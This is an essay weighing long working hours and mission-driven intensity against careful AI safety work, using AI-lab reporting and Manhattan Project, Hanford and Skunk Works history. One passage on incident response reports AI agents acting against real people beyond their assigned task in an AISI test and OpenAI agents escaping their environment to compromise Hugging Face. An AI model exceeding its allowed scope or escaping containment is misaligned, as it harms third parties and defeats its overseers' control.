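# Whether mission-driven intensity is compatible with careful AI safety work

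## What do intensity, crunch and slack mean in AI safety work?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through systems acting in ways their makers did not intend. Much of this work happens inside AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, and these companies are racing one another. The Wall Street Journal article *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* (Olson and Bobrowsky, 2025) reported that top researchers and executives at the biggest labs regularly worked 80 to 100 hours a week.

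People in the field disagree about whether intensity is compatible with careful safety work. Some think the two go together, because people who believe in a goal work harder at all of it, including checking. Josh Batson, a research scientist at the AI lab Anthropic, told Olson and Bobrowsky that the company's concern with ethical AI fuelled his work ethic, and that he and his colleagues were trying to understand models faster than the models changed. Others think the two conflict. Spencer Greenberg, founder of the psychology website ClearerThinking.org, argued in an interview with Rodriguez (2026) that fear prepares people for short bursts of action, and that living in a permanent emergency damages their health and judgement. A third view is that it depends on the task, since a driven team may be good at finding new ideas but bad at deciding whether a model is fit for release.

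### Hours, pace, focus and commitment

Mission-driven intensity is sustained, largely voluntary hard work by people who believe their goal matters greatly. The word "intensity" combines four things that can vary separately: how long a person works (hours), how much they try to get done in that time (pace), how few things they work on at once (focus), and what they will give up for the goal (commitment).

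Employers often ask for several of these at once. Orosz (2025) collected examples from AI startups in *The Pulse #142*, an issue of a newsletter for software engineers. One was a job description at the company Lovable that asked for "Long hours, high pace" and mentioned the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. People with "short timelines" expect AI to become able to transform or endanger the world within a few years, and they can use that belief to justify any of the four.

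The pace of work can rise while hours stay the same. Researchers at Berkeley interviewed people who used AI tools at work, and one told them that the expected free time never came: "You just work the same amount or even more" (Fortune, 2026). Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the AI startup Thinking Machines Lab, resigned in July 2026 after what she described as the most illness-prone seven months of her life. According to IT之家's *AI竞赛背后，从业者健康成为新代价* (2026), a Chinese news report, Weng told colleagues that she could no longer keep up the pace a startup demands, though we can't infer from this how many hours she worked.

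It is also consistent to favor total focus and be wary of long hours, as Nathan Lambert is. Lambert helps build the open language models called Olmo and rowed competitively at university. In Interconnects' *Burning out*, he likens model building to elite sport because both require complete focus and are decided by very small margins. But he also draws a lesson about rest from rowing. He writes that mental sharpness can decline faster than physical performance, and that overwork pushes people into narrower and less creative approaches.

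An organisation can eventually lose the extra hours it seemed to gain from its staff's commitment. In April 2026 Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of AGI deployment, told staff that she had postponed medical tests and new therapies so as not to "miss a single day of work". In the same note, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026), she announced several weeks of medical leave and conceded that she had "pushed a little too far". IT之家 reported that she later gave up her full-time post.

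People on both sides of the argument use evidence about one of these four things to settle questions about another. If a small team concentrates on a single problem and solves it, that supports focus but is only weak evidence for an 80-hour week. An experiment on sleep-deprived volunteers is relevant to working hours, but it gives no reason to think that people who care deeply about the outcome have worse judgement than people who don't.

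### Crunch and slack

Crunch is a period in which an employer expects staff to work far beyond normal hours to meet a deadline, so long hours with no deadline don't count as crunch. Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025) distinguishes a burst of work from a regular "996" schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week (72 hours). A permanent 996 schedule may tire people just as much, but it has no end date, so they can't plan to recover afterward.

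At an AI lab, the deadline is usually a launch date. Release pressure is the pressure on staff to meet one that the company chose for commercial or competitive reasons. If the lab won't move the launch, this pressure can lead it to shorten the testing window, which is the time between a model being ready for safety tests and the decision to release it.

The phrase "crunch time" has a second meaning in AI safety. In Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra uses it for a possible period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Someone can expect that period to come soon and still oppose overtime today.

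Slack is time, staff or capacity that nobody has committed in advance. If a tester notices an odd answer from a model but is fully booked that week, they have to either drop another check to find the cause or leave the answer unexplained. A free day would let them investigate it. Even someone who works only 40 hours a week has no slack if all of those hours are committed.

People can also give up their own slack without a manager taking it away. Madhavi Sewak, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Olson and Bobrowsky that people there don't want to leave ideas unexplored, so they spend their free time chasing new ones. That may be a fine use of spare time in research, but it leaves a testing team with no reserve when something unexpected turns up.

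A shortage of slack elsewhere in a company also limits safety work. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in December 2025 that a model such as Google's Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from speed to the number of languages it handles. A change that improves safety can interfere with other requirements that nobody was thinking about, and the colleagues who have to check for this are busy. Shah therefore thinks a lab can make only a few safety improvements at a time, however many good ones its safety team proposes.

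### Three kinds of safety work

Safety research looks for new ways to understand models or make them safe. Part of that work is deciding what text to train a model on. Shah said that two or three years before the interview, many people liked the idea of adding more writing about AI safety to the training data, so that the model would be a better assistant to safety researchers. Opinion has since almost reversed. Researchers would now rather filter these texts out, because they worry that a model could pick up the persona of a malicious AI from them or learn in detail which safeguards its makers plan to use against it. The earlier idea looks like a mistake, but it did little harm because labs were free to drop it. Shah used the story to argue against binding promises, since a lab that had promised to keep adding the data would have been stuck with the mistake.

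Safety assurance consists of testing, review and release decisions. Shah told Wiblin that before every launch, Google DeepMind tests whether the new model will, for example, help a user write a suicide note or incite violence, and does not launch it if the results are bad enough. Shah thinks the safety community generally puts too much weight on tests before release. He makes an exception for tests like these because small changes late in training can alter how a model tends to behave, so a new version may fail tests that the last one passed. If the testers miss a fault, it reaches everyone who uses the model.

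Incident response is urgent work to contain a harm or fault that has already appeared. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people during one of its security tests, well beyond the task it had given them. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest tests of that kind, tightened the agents' internet access, set up live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests, then resumed most of them around the start of October. OpenAI also paused parts of its model development in 2026 after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Delay is an error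 in such work because harm may continue while people deliberate. Only part of the work is rushed, though. AISI's pause stopped the danger, and the repairs then took weeks.

The same loss of quality can matter more in assurance than in research. If a research team tries 20 independent ideas, each with a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the team works half as long again and tries 30 ideas, but tiredness cuts the chance of each to 4%, the chance of at least one success still rises to about 71%. Now suppose a testing team is checking a model with 20 independent dangerous faults and has a 95% chance of catching each one. The chance that it catches them all is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If tiredness raises the miss rate from 5% to 6%, that chance falls to about 29%. Extra hours don't offset this drop, because the number of faults depends on the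 model, not on how long the testers work.

Testers could use the extra hours to check everything twice, which is a fair argument for long hours. If the two checks were independent and each missed 6% of faults, only 0.36% of faults would get through, and the testers would catch all 20 about 93% of the time. But a second check by the same tired person, with the same blind spots, isn't independent and is worth much less than a check by somebody fresh. The numbers are invented, and real faults are neither equal nor independent, so the example shows only the direction of the effect, not its size.

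Job titles don't reliably show what kind of work someone does. Shah said that his own team now needs people who will get an obvious improvement into the product more than it needs people who want to find the ideal method and write a paper about it. Although this is a research team's job, much of it is checking that a change hasn't broken something else, and a mistake there can do the same kind of damage as a mistake in assurance. An argument for intensity based on researchers' freedom to fail therefore applies to less of a safety researcher's week than the title suggests.

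### Reported working hours at AI labs

An October 2025 Wall Street Journal article by Olson and Bobrowsky is still the best-known account of hours inside the labs. They wrote that the 80-to-100-hour weeks were concentrated in a relatively small group. Many in the group were trying to improve the core models or build new abilities into products, and they often stayed after lower-paid colleagues had gone home. Several top researchers compared the circumstances to war. Batson described the pace, saying that he and his colleagues were trying to "speedrun 20 years of scientific progress in two years". Lambert, who knows the work first-hand, called the comparison with war "out of touch" while real wars were going on.

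In August 2026 the BBC published interviews with current and former staff at several AI companies, which TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs...* (2026) summarises. Some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic described working more than 90 hours a week during major development pushes that lasted for weeks. Staff call such periods before a release "sprints", and they fit the definition of crunch. One former technical employee of OpenAI worked at least 70 hours in most weeks before leaving in 2025, and now works 50 to 60 hours a week at another AI startup, except during sprints. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered the BBC's request for comment.

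WIRED reported in mid-2025 that some OpenAI staff were working up to 80 hours a week, while the company was pausing most of its operations for a week, as The Decoder noted. Orosz found that the startup Cognition expects more than 80 hours a week from its staff. Fortune (2025) reported that Google co-founder Sergey Brin has recommended 60 hours a week to staff working on Gemini, calling it the "sweet spot" for productivity.

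It is harder to tell how much of this is voluntary. The people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal said repeatedly that they worked long hours by choice. But the former OpenAI employee described to the BBC regular "crisis meetings" and harsh performance reviews that could end in sudden layoffs. Workers at Meta said they had been "drafted" onto AI teams. Someone who fears a bad review may well say, and believe, that they chose the hours.

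These figures are anecdotal. They come from interviews and company statements rather than timesheets or a representative survey, and most of the people who gave them are anonymous. Batson and Sewak spoke under their own names, but neither is quoted giving their own weekly hours. The only hard data in the Wall Street Journal article comes from the expense-management firm Ramp, which recorded a rise in Saturday takeaway orders on company cards in San Francisco. The rise suggests that more people were in the office at weekends, but it cannot show for how long or at which companies. Axios also cautioned that the most extreme hours seem limited to a small circle of very highly paid experts.

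The reports give the least detail about safety staff. Olson and Bobrowsky mention "captains" who take short rotations to watch a model's outputs closely, but don't say whether they belong to safety teams or how long their shifts are. Greenberg surveyed about 80 people who work on AI safety and other high-stakes causes, and 68% had difficulty switching off from work, but this measures strain rather than working hours, and the sample goes well beyond the labs. The same limits apply to the Financial Times story that several AISI testers took leave or counselling in 2026, which 이 (2026) retells in *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?"). None of these accounts gives the weekly hours of the people who run a lab's safety tests before a launch.

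## Did wartime intensity make the Manhattan Project succeed, and was the work careful?

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is an obvious precedent for AI researchers who compare their work to a war. General Leslie Groves ran it. Physicists under Robert Oppenheimer designed the bombs at Los Alamos, New Mexico, while plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, produced the uranium and plutonium. The project achieved a very difficult goal before the war ended, and its scientists worked hard for a cause most of them believed in. This doesn't mean that their effort made the project succeed, or that they worked carefully.

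### The case that intensity worked

The main evidence that wartime intensity made the project succeed is its speed. Physicists discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus by a neutron, at the end of 1938. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) counts six and a half years from that discovery to a working bomb. The US government took no serious part for the first half-year, then left the matter for three years to a badly run committee with few resources. It committed itself fully only in September 1942, when it put Groves in charge, and it spent more than a hundred times as much in the next three years as in the previous three. According to *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg 1995), the scientists at Los Alamos made the weapons "essentially from scratch in less than three years".

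Many of the project's scientists feared a German bomb. Glenn Seaborg, whose team first isolated plutonium, told the Academy of Achievement about a terrifying period when they thought they were "losing the race with Adolf Hitler". Oppenheimer also inspired people. At first, his lack of any plan or deadlines shocked Robert Wilson, who later headed the research division. But in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, Wilson recalled that Oppenheimer fixed this within a few months. Wilson also said he always felt about a foot taller in Oppenheimer's presence.

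Richard Feynman's *Los Alamos From Below* gives the most striking example of how a sense of mission can speed up work. As a young physicist, Feynman took over a group of soldiers who ran calculating machines but hadn't been told what the numbers were for. By his account, they had finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer then got permission to tell them the purpose. They began working nights without supervision, invented better methods, and finished nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate. This is one man's recollection, and new methods explain part of the gain, but the soldiers found many of those methods after they learned why the work mattered.

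The Japanese bomb programme offers a rough contrast. In Time's *What the Physicist Saw*, Hidetake Kakihana, who worked on it, said that he and many colleagues disliked the military government and deliberately worked slowly. Japan also had only about 100 researchers on the project and struggled to get uranium, so low morale can't be the whole reason it failed.

### A large and expensive project

Some groups at Los Alamos were small bands of gifted people, but the project as a whole was not. At its peak in June 1944 it employed a little over 125,000 people, nearly one in every thousand in the United States. Bad conditions drove so many away that Ord puts the total who worked on it at around 500,000. He estimates that they put in about 220,000 person-years, an average of only about five months each. Los Alamos accounted for 4% of the cost and Oak Ridge for 60%.

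Most of the workforce didn't know what they were making, so the mission can't have driven them as it did the physicists. The official personnel history by the Manhattan District, the army organisation in charge, describes high turnover and absenteeism. Officials ran publicity campaigns that appealed to workers' patriotism, and interviewed people who were leaving to persuade them to stay. The magazine Distillations reports that DuPont, the chemical company that built and ran the Hanford site, put on Christmas carnivals there partly to limit turnover.

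The managers also spent heavily to avoid depending on any single idea. They developed a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb at the same time, and tried several ways of separating uranium in parallel. The uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs. Ord notes that the first bomb of each type was still ready within three days of the other, which he attributes to strict scheduling and a willingness to pay for it.

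A second line of work also rescued the plutonium bomb. Its designers discovered that plutonium from a reactor would start to react too early in a simple design that fired one piece into another. They had to use implosion instead, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. Luckily, they had already begun to consider it. Parallel routes aren't strictly slack, because each had its own staff and budget, but they served a similar purpose. The whole programme cost $1.83 billion, about nine days of American war spending, and few organisations in a hurry can afford parallel routes on that scale.

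Haste probably lost the project its best method of separating uranium. Ord writes that the American and Soviet teams committed too quickly to one basic design of centrifuge, a machine that separates heavier from lighter atoms by spinning them. When the design gave trouble, they tried minor changes and then gave up. After the war, small teams made centrifuges work with fairly modest innovations, and the machines were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. Ord thinks wartime engineers could have done the same.

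His comparison between countries also suggests that checking mattered as much as effort. German scientists measured how well graphite would work in a reactor and got the wrong answer, perhaps because their samples were impure. They never found the mistake and gave up on graphite, which left them dependent on heavy water, a rare material. The Allies repeatedly sabotaged its main source, a plant in Norway. British scientists made the same error, but the Americans told them about it. Working longer hours would not have helped the Germans unless someone had repeated the measurement.

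### Hours and days off at Los Alamos

The evidence on hours at Los Alamos is mostly personal recollections, which point to a six-day week with long, irregular days. The physicist Harold Agnew told Time, "We worked six days a week to get the Bomb first". Laura Fermi, the wife of the physicist Enrico Fermi, recalls in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Women at Los Alamos* that she had a part-time clerical job, working three hours a morning, six days a week.

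Some people worked far beyond a normal day. Elsie McMillan said in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Life at Los Alamos* that her husband, the physicist Edwin McMillan, worked "all hours of the day and night". She remembered the husbands looking drawn and worried. In another recollection that the museum quotes, she called the community "deathly tired" and said that people drank heavily at its occasional parties to let off steam.

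Scientists on the Manhattan Project did take time off. *Then & now* (Spivey, 2022) reports that the leading physicists Oppenheimer, Fermi, Edward Teller and Hans Bethe belonged to a ski club whose members skied after working all week. The physicist Hugh Bradner filmed colleagues hiking, riding and swimming at weekends, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Hanford may have been harsher. Dale Babcock, a DuPont chemist, said in the museum's *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)* that people there worked seven days a week. Even so, the high point of his social life was a hike with two companions from 6:30 a.m. to 8 p.m.

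None of these people says how many hours they worked in a week. Agnew worked six days a week, as in a 996 schedule, but we don't know whether he worked twelve hours a day. Los Alamos is therefore a reasonable precedent for a six-day week with a regular day of rest, but a poor one for the 100-hour weeks that some AI researchers report.

### The spare channels at Hanford

Hanford's B Reactor, the first full-scale plutonium reactor, nearly failed in its first days, and spare capacity saved it. The reactor was a huge block of graphite with horizontal channels that held uranium fuel and cooling water. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons. Some of these split more nuclei and keep the reaction going, while others turn uranium into plutonium. The reaction dies out if other materials, such as the water or the aluminium tubes, absorb too many neutrons. According to Babcock, the designers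 had a surplus of only about 2% to cover all such losses.

The physicists calculated that about 1,500 channels would be enough. They had measured how strongly every material in the reactor absorbed neutrons, but Bankoff (2004) points out in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* that they took all these measurements at or near zero power. They couldn't have seen the effect of a substance that builds up only at high power.

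John Wheeler, a physicist working with DuPont, had worried about this. The barn is the unit physicists use for how readily a nucleus captures neutrons. The strongest absorber then known measured about 50,000 barns, and Wheeler calculated that the fragments of split uranium would cause serious trouble only if one of them exceeded about 150,000. He and Babcock went to Oak Ridge to look for signs of such a fragment in a smaller reactor, but the operators had not calibrated their instruments well enough to help. Babcock thought he had the standing to insist on better measurements, but he let the matter drop because he needed the operators' goodwill and there was too much else to worry about. In 1986 he was still unsure whether that had been right.

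The extra channels came from a more general argument. Engineers kept adding instruments and safety rods to the design, and each used up a little of the surplus reactivity. Babcock and George Graves, a senior DuPont engineer, took this problem to the company's manufacturing managers on a Saturday afternoon. The reactor's shielding blocks were almost ready to leave the factory, and only the factory could drill more holes in them. Babcock compared spare reactivity to money in the bank, which the operators could later spend on whatever they needed. The managers were only half convinced, but they agreed after the manufacturer told them the change would take about a week. Babcock was unpopular with them for several weeks. Some scientists also complained of DuPont's "excessive caution", according to *Xenon Poisoning*, part of a history of the project. The finished reactor had 2,004 channels, about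 a third more than the physicists had asked for.

Operators started the reactor around midnight on 26 September 1944, as veterans recount in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Control Room*. The power rose past 100 megawatts, then began to fall. The operators pulled out the control rods, which absorb neutrons, but the power kept falling, and by Wednesday evening the reactor had stopped. Crawford Greenewalt, DuPont's technical director, plotted the decline and recognised the pattern of radioactive decay. Wheeler picked out three likely pairs of fragments, and three teams calculated what each would do and found that iodine and xenon fitted.

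Splitting uranium produces iodine-135, which turns within hours into xenon-135. By Babcock's figure, xenon-135 has a neutron-absorption cross-section of about 3.5 million barns, more than twenty times Wheeler's danger level. As the reactor runs, xenon builds up and absorbs neutrons until the chain reaction stops, which engineers call xenon poisoning. The reactor can start again after enough xenon has decayed, but then it makes more.

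The operators solved the problem by loading more uranium into the spare channels. Bankoff writes that the first additional fuel only delayed the shutdown, and that the power held steady once they had loaded around 1,950 channels. The operators removed the first batch of irradiated fuel on Christmas Day, and Los Alamos received its first plutonium on 2 February 1945.

Veterans disagree about who deserves credit for the margin. Bankoff credits Hood Worthington, head of DuPont's design effort, who had ordered a one-third margin because that was normal practice in chemical engineering. A profile by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says that George Graves insisted on the margin at Wheeler's urging, and that Wheeler called him "the hero of the story". A Hanford veteran says in *The Control Room* that Greenewalt got 500 more tubes after asking Groves who would be blamed if the plant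 failed. Several of these accounts could be partly true. In all of them, someone at DuPont wanted a margin above the physicists' figure, though Wheeler, himself a physicist, had pressed the company hardest about fission products.

They also disagree about how much the margin mattered. Bankoff thinks the reactor might have been useless without it. Babcock thought it would have run, but would probably have made no more than 100 grams of plutonium a day at first, instead of the planned 250. The core of a plutonium bomb weighed 6.2 kilograms (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000, *A Review of Criticality Accidents*). One reactor would need about 25 days to make that much at the planned rate and 62 days at Babcock's. So even by Babcock's estimate, a week's delay at the factory saved more than a month for every core.

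Nobody at DuPont had predicted xenon poisoning, which makes the episode good evidence for slack, since a reserve is most useful against problems nobody has thought of. The company also built slack into the plant that extracted plutonium from the fuel. Its designers couldn't yet know how much plutonium workers could safely gather in one place, because there was too little of it to test. Hugh Paxton, a Los Alamos veteran whose history of the subject appears in Schlesser's *Nuclear Criticality Safety*, says a generous design let operators run the plant cautiously until they had the answer.

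### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The project's scientists also examined whether their weapon could destroy the world. At a meeting of theorists in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that a bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse together. The energy released could heat the surrounding air and make more nitrogen fuse, spreading the fire around the planet. Ord treats this as a potential existential risk, a threat to humanity's whole future. Hans Bethe soon concluded that it wouldn't happen, and Oppenheimer's theorists returned to the calculation later in the war.

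Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in a Los Alamos report, LA-602. At each temperature, they compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot gas would lose as radiation. The reaction could spread only if the gain was larger than the loss. Nobody had measured the fusion rate properly, so they assumed a very high one, which biased the result towards finding a danger. The loss was still larger at every temperature. They added that no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to start the reaction.

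This safety analysis was good in several ways. The theorists asked the question three years before the first test, the man who had raised the alarm helped to examine it, they used pessimistic assumptions, and they reached the right answer. The work needed only a few theorists calculating on paper, so it didn't conflict with the construction schedule.

The check had weaknesses too. LA-602 is dated August 1946, a year after the first test and the bombing of two cities, so the fullest written version came too late to inform either decision. LA-602 conceded that its argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and it called for more work. Secrecy meant that only insiders could look for mistakes, and insiders can miss large ones. In 1954 designers at Los Alamos expected about 6 megatons from a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo and got 15, because they had assumed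 that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. If the theorists had similarly underestimated how readily nitrogen would react, they would have had no chance to correct the error after the first test.

### The fatal accidents of 1945 and 1946

Los Alamos was much less careful when people handled plutonium themselves. A piece of plutonium becomes critical, meaning it can sustain a chain reaction, when there is enough of it or the material around it reflects enough neutrons back. Bomb designers needed to know exactly when this would happen, so experimenters built up reflecting material around a core bit by bit while watching neutron counters. Paxton writes that they did this by hand "because of wartime urgency", and that the practice continued until it had killed a second person.

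The scientists already knew the work was dangerous. *Lessons Learned From Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) describes earlier experiments in which a uranium cylinder slid down a wire through a ring of uranium compound, making the assembly critical for an instant. The observers called this "tickling the tail of the dragon" and released the cylinder with a cord from behind a concrete wall. Two of the drops, about ten months before the second death, gave much larger bursts of radiation than planned, but the wall and the distance kept the doses low.

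On 21 August 1945, six days after Japan announced its surrender, Harry Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a plutonium core. The only other person present was a guard, who was not helping with the experiment. McLaughlin and colleagues report that as Daghlian moved the last brick over the stack, the counters showed that adding it would make the assembly supercritical, meaning the chain reaction would grow out of control. As he drew back his hand, the brick slipped and fell onto the centre. He quickly pushed it off, but he had already received a fatal dose of radiation.

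The laboratory responded by forbidding people to do hazardous experiments alone. Malenfant mentions no other new procedure. Nine months later, on 21 May 1946, the physicist Louis Slotin made a similar mistake with the same core while several other people were in the room. Raemer Schreiber, who was there to check parts for a coming series of bomb tests, wrote an account a week later, which Malenfant reprints. Alvin Graves, a physicist who was going to do experiments while Slotin was away, asked to see how the experiment was done. Slotin first said that he lacked the materials, then remembered the cores that colleagues had brought in for testing and offered to do it "in about two minutes". Schreiber joked that he would leave if it took two minutes, but would stay if Slotin took half an hour.

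Slotin lowered a beryllium shell over the core. According to McLaughlin and colleagues, only the tip of a screwdriver under one edge of the shell kept the gap open. Schreiber says that Slotin had put in wedges as a safety device and that they failed. The shell dropped, and Schreiber, who was working at a bench about fifteen feet away, saw a blue flash and felt a wave of heat. Slotin flipped the shell off, which stopped the reaction. He died nine days later, and seven other people received significant doses.

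Schreiber and Malenfant explain the accident differently. Schreiber refused to call Slotin criminally negligent, since Slotin had at least nominally followed the existing rules and others in the room knew enough to object. He firmly opposed any attempt to establish legal responsibility, but thought that if anyone tried, nearly everyone in the room should be held equally responsible because they had kept quiet. Malenfant, writing with fifty years of hindsight, says that management "was negligent" because it set up neither effective safety controls nor proper procedures. Much of Schreiber's account supports that view. Staff who trusted Slotin's skill weren't likely to interrupt him, and nobody in the room had the job of doing so. Schreiber's own recommendations would have changed this by sending each plan to several people who could veto it and appointing observers to stop anything dangerous.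 He also suggested moving people to other work as soon as they stopped feeling nervous.

None of these accounts mentions tiredness, so the accidents aren't evidence that long hours kill people. Urgency doesn't explain them well either, since Daghlian died after an experiment done when the fighting was over, and Slotin's demonstration served no deadline. But the war contributed to the danger, because the laboratory adopted a bad method, hand assembly, to save time. It kept the method after the fighting ended because experts who had done it safely many times had grown used to the risk.

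The contrast with Hanford suggests that intensity alone doesn't determine how careful people are. DuPont's engineers were in as much of a hurry as anyone, yet their reactor had 29 safety rods that could drop in within about three seconds, and each of its 2,004 tubes had a pressure gauge that could shut the reactor down by itself. Schreiber wrote that in Slotin's experiment, Slotin himself was the safety device. Part of this difference comes from the work, since a plant that runs for years justifies more equipment than a single experiment. But DuPont also brought habits from the chemical industry, where wide margins were routine, while Los Alamos relied on the judgement of a few admired individuals.

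Production pressure kept causing trouble after the war. McLaughlin and colleagues reviewed 22 criticality accidents at nuclear processing plants in several countries. Most happened in the peak years of the Cold War, when high output seemed to matter above all. The rate had fallen markedly by the late 1960s, which they attribute to written standards and attention from senior managers. The Cold War and its weapons programmes continued, so nuclear work had become safer without anyone abandoning the goal.

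### Carrying on after Germany's defeat

Many of the scientists had joined the project because they feared a German bomb, but by early 1945 Germany was plainly losing. Robert Wilson put up notices for a meeting about the "Impact of the Gadget" (the bomb). Oppenheimer warned him that he would get into trouble with the security officers and suggested dropping the idea. Wilson held the meeting anyway, and about 20 people came to discuss why they were still making a bomb.

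Oppenheimer came too, and dominated the discussion. He pointed out that governments were about to meet in San Francisco to found the United Nations. Those present worried that the army might keep the bomb secret after the war, and that countries would then design the peace without knowing it existed. They agreed that they should finish the bomb and demonstrate it. In his National Museum of Nuclear Science & History interview 37 years later, Wilson called this a "rationalization". It was still a real argument, and Wilson had made room for people to disagree with it. But the laboratory's director had answered the question, with a new reason to continue the work.

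Other scientists don't seem to have considered stopping. In Web of Stories' *The Manhattan Project and its influence on scientists*, the computer designer Danny Hillis, who knew Feynman well, passes on Feynman's recollection of the day Germany surrendered. The scientists were so close to success and so absorbed in the technical work that stopping "never really occurred to them". This account is second-hand and was given more than seventy years later, but it fits Wilson's memory that few people came to his meeting.

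Another explanation, besides momentum, is that the war with Japan was still going on, and a scientist could reasonably think that a bomb would shorten it. Some scientists also reconsidered how to use the weapon, but not whether to build it. In Chicago, a committee of seven or eight scientists led by James Franck, including Seaborg, considered whether to use it on Japan. The Chicago laboratory had finished most of its share of the work by then, which may have given its staff more time to think.

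Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, did leave. He had joined because he feared a German bomb. He came to doubt that he should be there, but stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. Towards the end of 1944 he learned that they had given up long before. He decided that "my presence there was no longer justified", as quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, and he resigned and went back to England. The introduction to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* calls him the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons. Ord puts the project's scientific staff at 6,000 to 10,000.

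Rotblat had a clear test for when to stop, which most of his colleagues seem to have lacked. He had decided what the work was for, so he knew to stop when a single piece of news removed that reason. A shared mission can make stopping harder, because people who have given up a great deal for a goal have a strong reason to look for another justification when the first one fails. We can't infer from Rotblat's departure how many others had doubts, since people may stay for pay, loyalty or fear of the authorities.

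## Do small teams under pressure produce more breakthroughs?

The Manhattan Project was too big to show what a small team can do by working very hard. Founders who believe in small, driven teams usually point to startups and company projects instead. The evidence that small groups and commitment help produce breakthroughs is much better than the evidence that long hours do.

### The founders' case

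Google co-founder Sergey Brin justified his 60-hour recommendation by pointing to the competition. In a February 2025 memo to the Gemini staff, quoted by Windows Central, he wrote that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot" and that Google would have to "turbocharge our efforts" to win. According to Fortune, he also called people who do the bare minimum "highly demoralizing to everyone else". But AIwire's *Google Co-Founder Pushes AI Team to Work 60-Hour Weeks in AGI Race* (2025) quotes his warning that people who put in a lot more than 60 hours "can burn out or lose creativity", so defenders of the 100-hour week can't cite him.

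In November 2022, soon after buying Twitter, Elon Musk emailed the staff that they would need to be "extremely hardcore", which meant "working long hours at high intensity". Tesla North's *Breakthrough Twitter 2.0 Requires ‘Working Long Hours at High Intensity’*, which reproduces the email, reports that he had already laid off about half the company. Staff had until 5 p.m. the next day to accept on an online form or leave with three months' severance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Tells Staff Accept ‘Hardcore’ Twitter or Leave in Email* (2022). An ultimatum like this selects for commitment, but it may also drive out good engineers who have small children or can easily find another job.

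Paul Graham, a programmer who co-founded the startup Viaweb and the startup investor Y Combinator, makes the most careful version of the case in *How to Work Hard* (2021). He argues that the best work takes natural ability, practice and effort, and that since people can't do much about their ability, in practice they have to work very hard. One of his examples is Bill Gates, who said he never took a day off in his twenties.

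Graham doesn't think everyone should work every waking hour, though, because work gets worse past a certain limit. His own limit is about five hours a day for the harder kinds of writing and programming, but he could work on his startup "all the time", at least for the three years he ran it. He thinks people who admire overwork are showing off, if only to themselves. He also writes that a deep interest in a subject makes people work harder than discipline can.

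There are good reasons why a small, committed team might be fast. An engineer who sits near the person building a part can find out within the hour whether it fits. Small teams also spend less time coordinating. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to keep each other informed, which comes to 10 pairs for five people and 1,225 for 50. Organisations reduce this number by dividing people into groups, but the groups then have to coordinate with each other.

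This gives founders a decent argument for long hours. A manager who needs 50% more work done can hire 50% more people or ask the existing staff to work 60 hours a week instead of 40. New hires need training and add to the meetings, while the existing staff already know the problem. The argument holds if people work nearly as well in the last 20 hours of the week as in the first 40, which depends on how tiredness affects their work.

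### Lockheed's XP-80 jet

In June 1943 the US Army wanted a jet fighter to match Germany's Messerschmitt 262, and Kelly Johnson, chief engineer at the aircraft company Lockheed, promised a prototype in 180 days. His team of 23 engineers and 105 production workers had the XP-80 ready in 143 days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TOP SECRET*. They worked partly in a rented circus tent. Their workshop became known as the Skunk Works, a name companies still use for small teams with unusual freedom.

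The hours were long, but Johnson limited them. Lockheed Martin's *The P-80 Redefines Fast* (2020) gives the schedule as ten hours a day, six days a week. Milgrom's *Kelly Johnson to the Rescue* adds that Johnson forbade Sunday work because people who didn't rest got sick. He threatened to send the next man he caught there on a Sunday back to work on bombers.

The staff still got sick, and Milgrom writes that absences rose from between 25 and 30% to nearly half the staff or more. Smithsonian magazine's *Shooting Star* attributes the illness to the flu season, the secrecy and the draughty building as well as the schedule. If half the staff are absent, a 60-hour week averages 30 hours per person, which is less than a 40-hour week with everyone present. The schedule therefore gained much less working time than the 60 hours suggest, but we can't say that it lost time overall because we don't know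 how many would have fallen ill on shorter hours.

Even with perfect attendance, long hours can't explain most of the team's speed. A 60-hour week is one and a half times a 40-hour week, so if every hour had been equally productive, the team would have needed about 215 days at 40 hours a week. That would still have been remarkable, because by Milgrom's account no company had ever designed and built a prototype in anything close to 180 days.

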